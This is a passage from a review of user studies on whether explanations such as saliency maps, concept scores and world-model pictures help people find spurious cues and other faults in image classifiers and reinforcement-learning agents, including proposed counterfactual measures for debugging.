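Concept scores measure how much a network's answers depend on a concept the user defined in advance, such as stripes. They were the only explanation that led people to reject a faulty classifier, and they did so only when the researchers had told people about possible cues.

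With saliency maps, the median rating for faulty classifiers was 3, one point lower than without any explanation, so the maps raised some doubt. The difference was significant among people who did not know about the cues. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a tester who is undecided about a faulty medical system has not caught the fault. Telling people about the cues did not lower the median further, so although people need to know what to look for in a map, in this experiment that knowledge was not enough for them to catch the faults.

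### Practitioners with a choice of tools

Balayn and colleagues used a more realistic task. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to examine a classifier of ten bird species that a fictional intern had left behind. Six participants had little or no experience with computer vision, five had some, and seven had more than four years. The researchers had planted several kinds of bug. For example, every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other species' pictures did, so the network learned to identify the woodpecker by the cactus. Participants could use saliency maps, written descriptions of the features the network relied on, a table of its mistakes, and an expert's notes on each species.

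Participants scored one point for finding a bug and proposing a suitable fix, and half a point for finding a bug only. The average was 3.5, and some experienced participants found as many as seven. People with experience in computer vision generally found more than those without. Most of those who found one or none did not know where to start.

This study reports no strong link between people's expertise and the kinds of explanation they used. Most of the very experienced participants worked mainly with saliency maps, however, and gave familiarity as a reason. People with less experience moved more freely between maps and the other tools. Müller's review cites the study as evidence that AI experts rely on maps more than others do, which is a stronger claim than the reported results support.

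These two findings do not show that the experts found more bugs because they used maps. The experts also knew how to read a table of errors, which faults are common in training data, and how to fix them. No group worked without maps, so we can't tell how many bugs the experts would have found without them. The researchers also left three of the most experienced participants out of their charts. These three found fewer than two bugs, partly because they did not want to look at the network's features at all, so including them would narrow the experts' lead.

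The sessions are more informative about how people went wrong with the maps. Some participants assumed that whatever the map marked on a correctly classified picture was a good feature, and so judged the features on misclassified pictures to be bad. Others formed a theory from a handful of maps and never checked it. One decided early that the network was biased by colour, looked for confirmation in other species, and stopped searching. Developers most often recommend saliency maps for finding cases where the network is right for the wrong reason, but participants tended to overlook these cases unless the researchers nudged them or they came across one while looking into a visible mistake.

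Combining sources helped. In one case, the network misclassified a picture of an American goldfinch as a pine grosbeak. The written summaries showed that the network generally used red to recognise grosbeaks, and the picture and its map showed that the lighting had given this goldfinch a reddish patch. Neither source would have explained the mistake alone. Doing the same for an agent would require summaries of many games as well as the overlay of one.

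Finding a fault is also useful only if someone can act on it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) links finding a fault more directly to fixing it, using networks that classify pictures through visual concepts. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious so that the researchers could remove them and retrain the network. A saliency map offers no equivalent way to remove a concept, so a developer who sees a cactus highlighted on the map still has to work out how to make the network ignore it.

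### Showing what the agent expected

People without AI training can find the cause of an agent's failure if the explanation suits the question. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 people recruited online. The agents made coffee in a simple game world where the recipe might call for lava or milk straight from a cow, so common sense was little help. Each agent had trained in a world that never changed, and it failed or wandered when the researchers moved, blocked or removed one object.

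Their explanation uses a world model, a network that estimates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the chance of each next state given the current state and action. The researchers added a reverse model that estimates $P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, the chance of each earlier state given the action and the state that followed. Suppose the agent should have picked up a cup but walked past it. The forward model predicts the result of picking up the cup, and the reverse model uses that result to generate a picture of the situation in which the agent would have picked it up. If the picture has a table and the real kitchen does not, the agent probably walked past the cup because the table was missing.

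Everyone watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 people, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected, while the other 33 saw the snapshots without these pictures. To identify the cause, people chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

| What had changed | Correct with expected pictures | Correct without |
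|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every row. People took about as long with the extra pictures as without them, and reported less mental effort with them.

The last kind of change is the most relevant to spurious cues. The agent had come to depend on an object that the recipe did not need. Only 1 of the 33 people without the expected pictures worked this out, compared with 10 of the 37 who had them. That is a large improvement, but most people still missed the cause even when they could compare the two scenes side by side.

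A saliency map can mark only what is in the frame, so it would have particular difficulty showing that an object is missing. Singh and colleagues did not test a saliency map, so their result can't be used to rank the two displays. Their pictures also nearly gave the answer away, and one of the four snapshots always came from the moment when the agent went wrong. In practice, someone would first have to find that moment. The researchers had made the agents brittle on purpose, and the participants diagnosed a change in the kitchen but did not repair it or predict what the agent would do next.

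### Measures that would capture debugging

Gyevnar and Towers group their proposed objective measures by purpose, and one group is for debugging. By this they mean checking an agent before release and investigating its faults afterwards. One such measure is to ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently. If $\pi(s)$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s$, the viewer has to find a changed state $s'$ such that

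$$\pi(s') \neq \pi(s)$$

or such that $\pi(s')$ is one particular action. Their example is a soldier who protects villagers from skeletons. The soldier is heading north to defend a villager, and the viewer has to choose a change that would make it attack the nearest skeleton instead. Moving the villager three tiles closer is one answer. Researchers can check any answer by running the policy on the changed state, although finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computing.

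Of their measures, asking people how a change to the screen would affect the agent's move is best suited to spurious cues. Someone who understands the faulty *Breakout* agent should say that changing the hint pixels would change its move and that shifting the ball would not. Someone who has only noticed that the map highlights the top of the screen may not be able to work this out. Asking people to predict the agent's next action would be a poor test of whether they understand the fault, because the agent moves just as a good player does.

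Gyevnar and Towers also recommend recording how long people take, but warn that the times are very noisy. For developers, time may matter as much as accuracy, since most of them would find many faults eventually. None of the measures covers the last two steps of debugging. To cover them, a study would have to let people change the agent and then compare how well the repaired versions play.

No controlled study seems to have compared developers debugging newer systems, such as robots or computer-use agents, with and without attention maps. Engineers do use these maps to examine robot models, and they can test whether a map is accurate by blocking attention or masking parts of the scene. But an overlay could even slow developers down with a model like OpenVLA, whose actions can draw on image information through the prompt. A developer might assume the model ignored a dark patch on the camera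 image and look for the fault in the wrong place.
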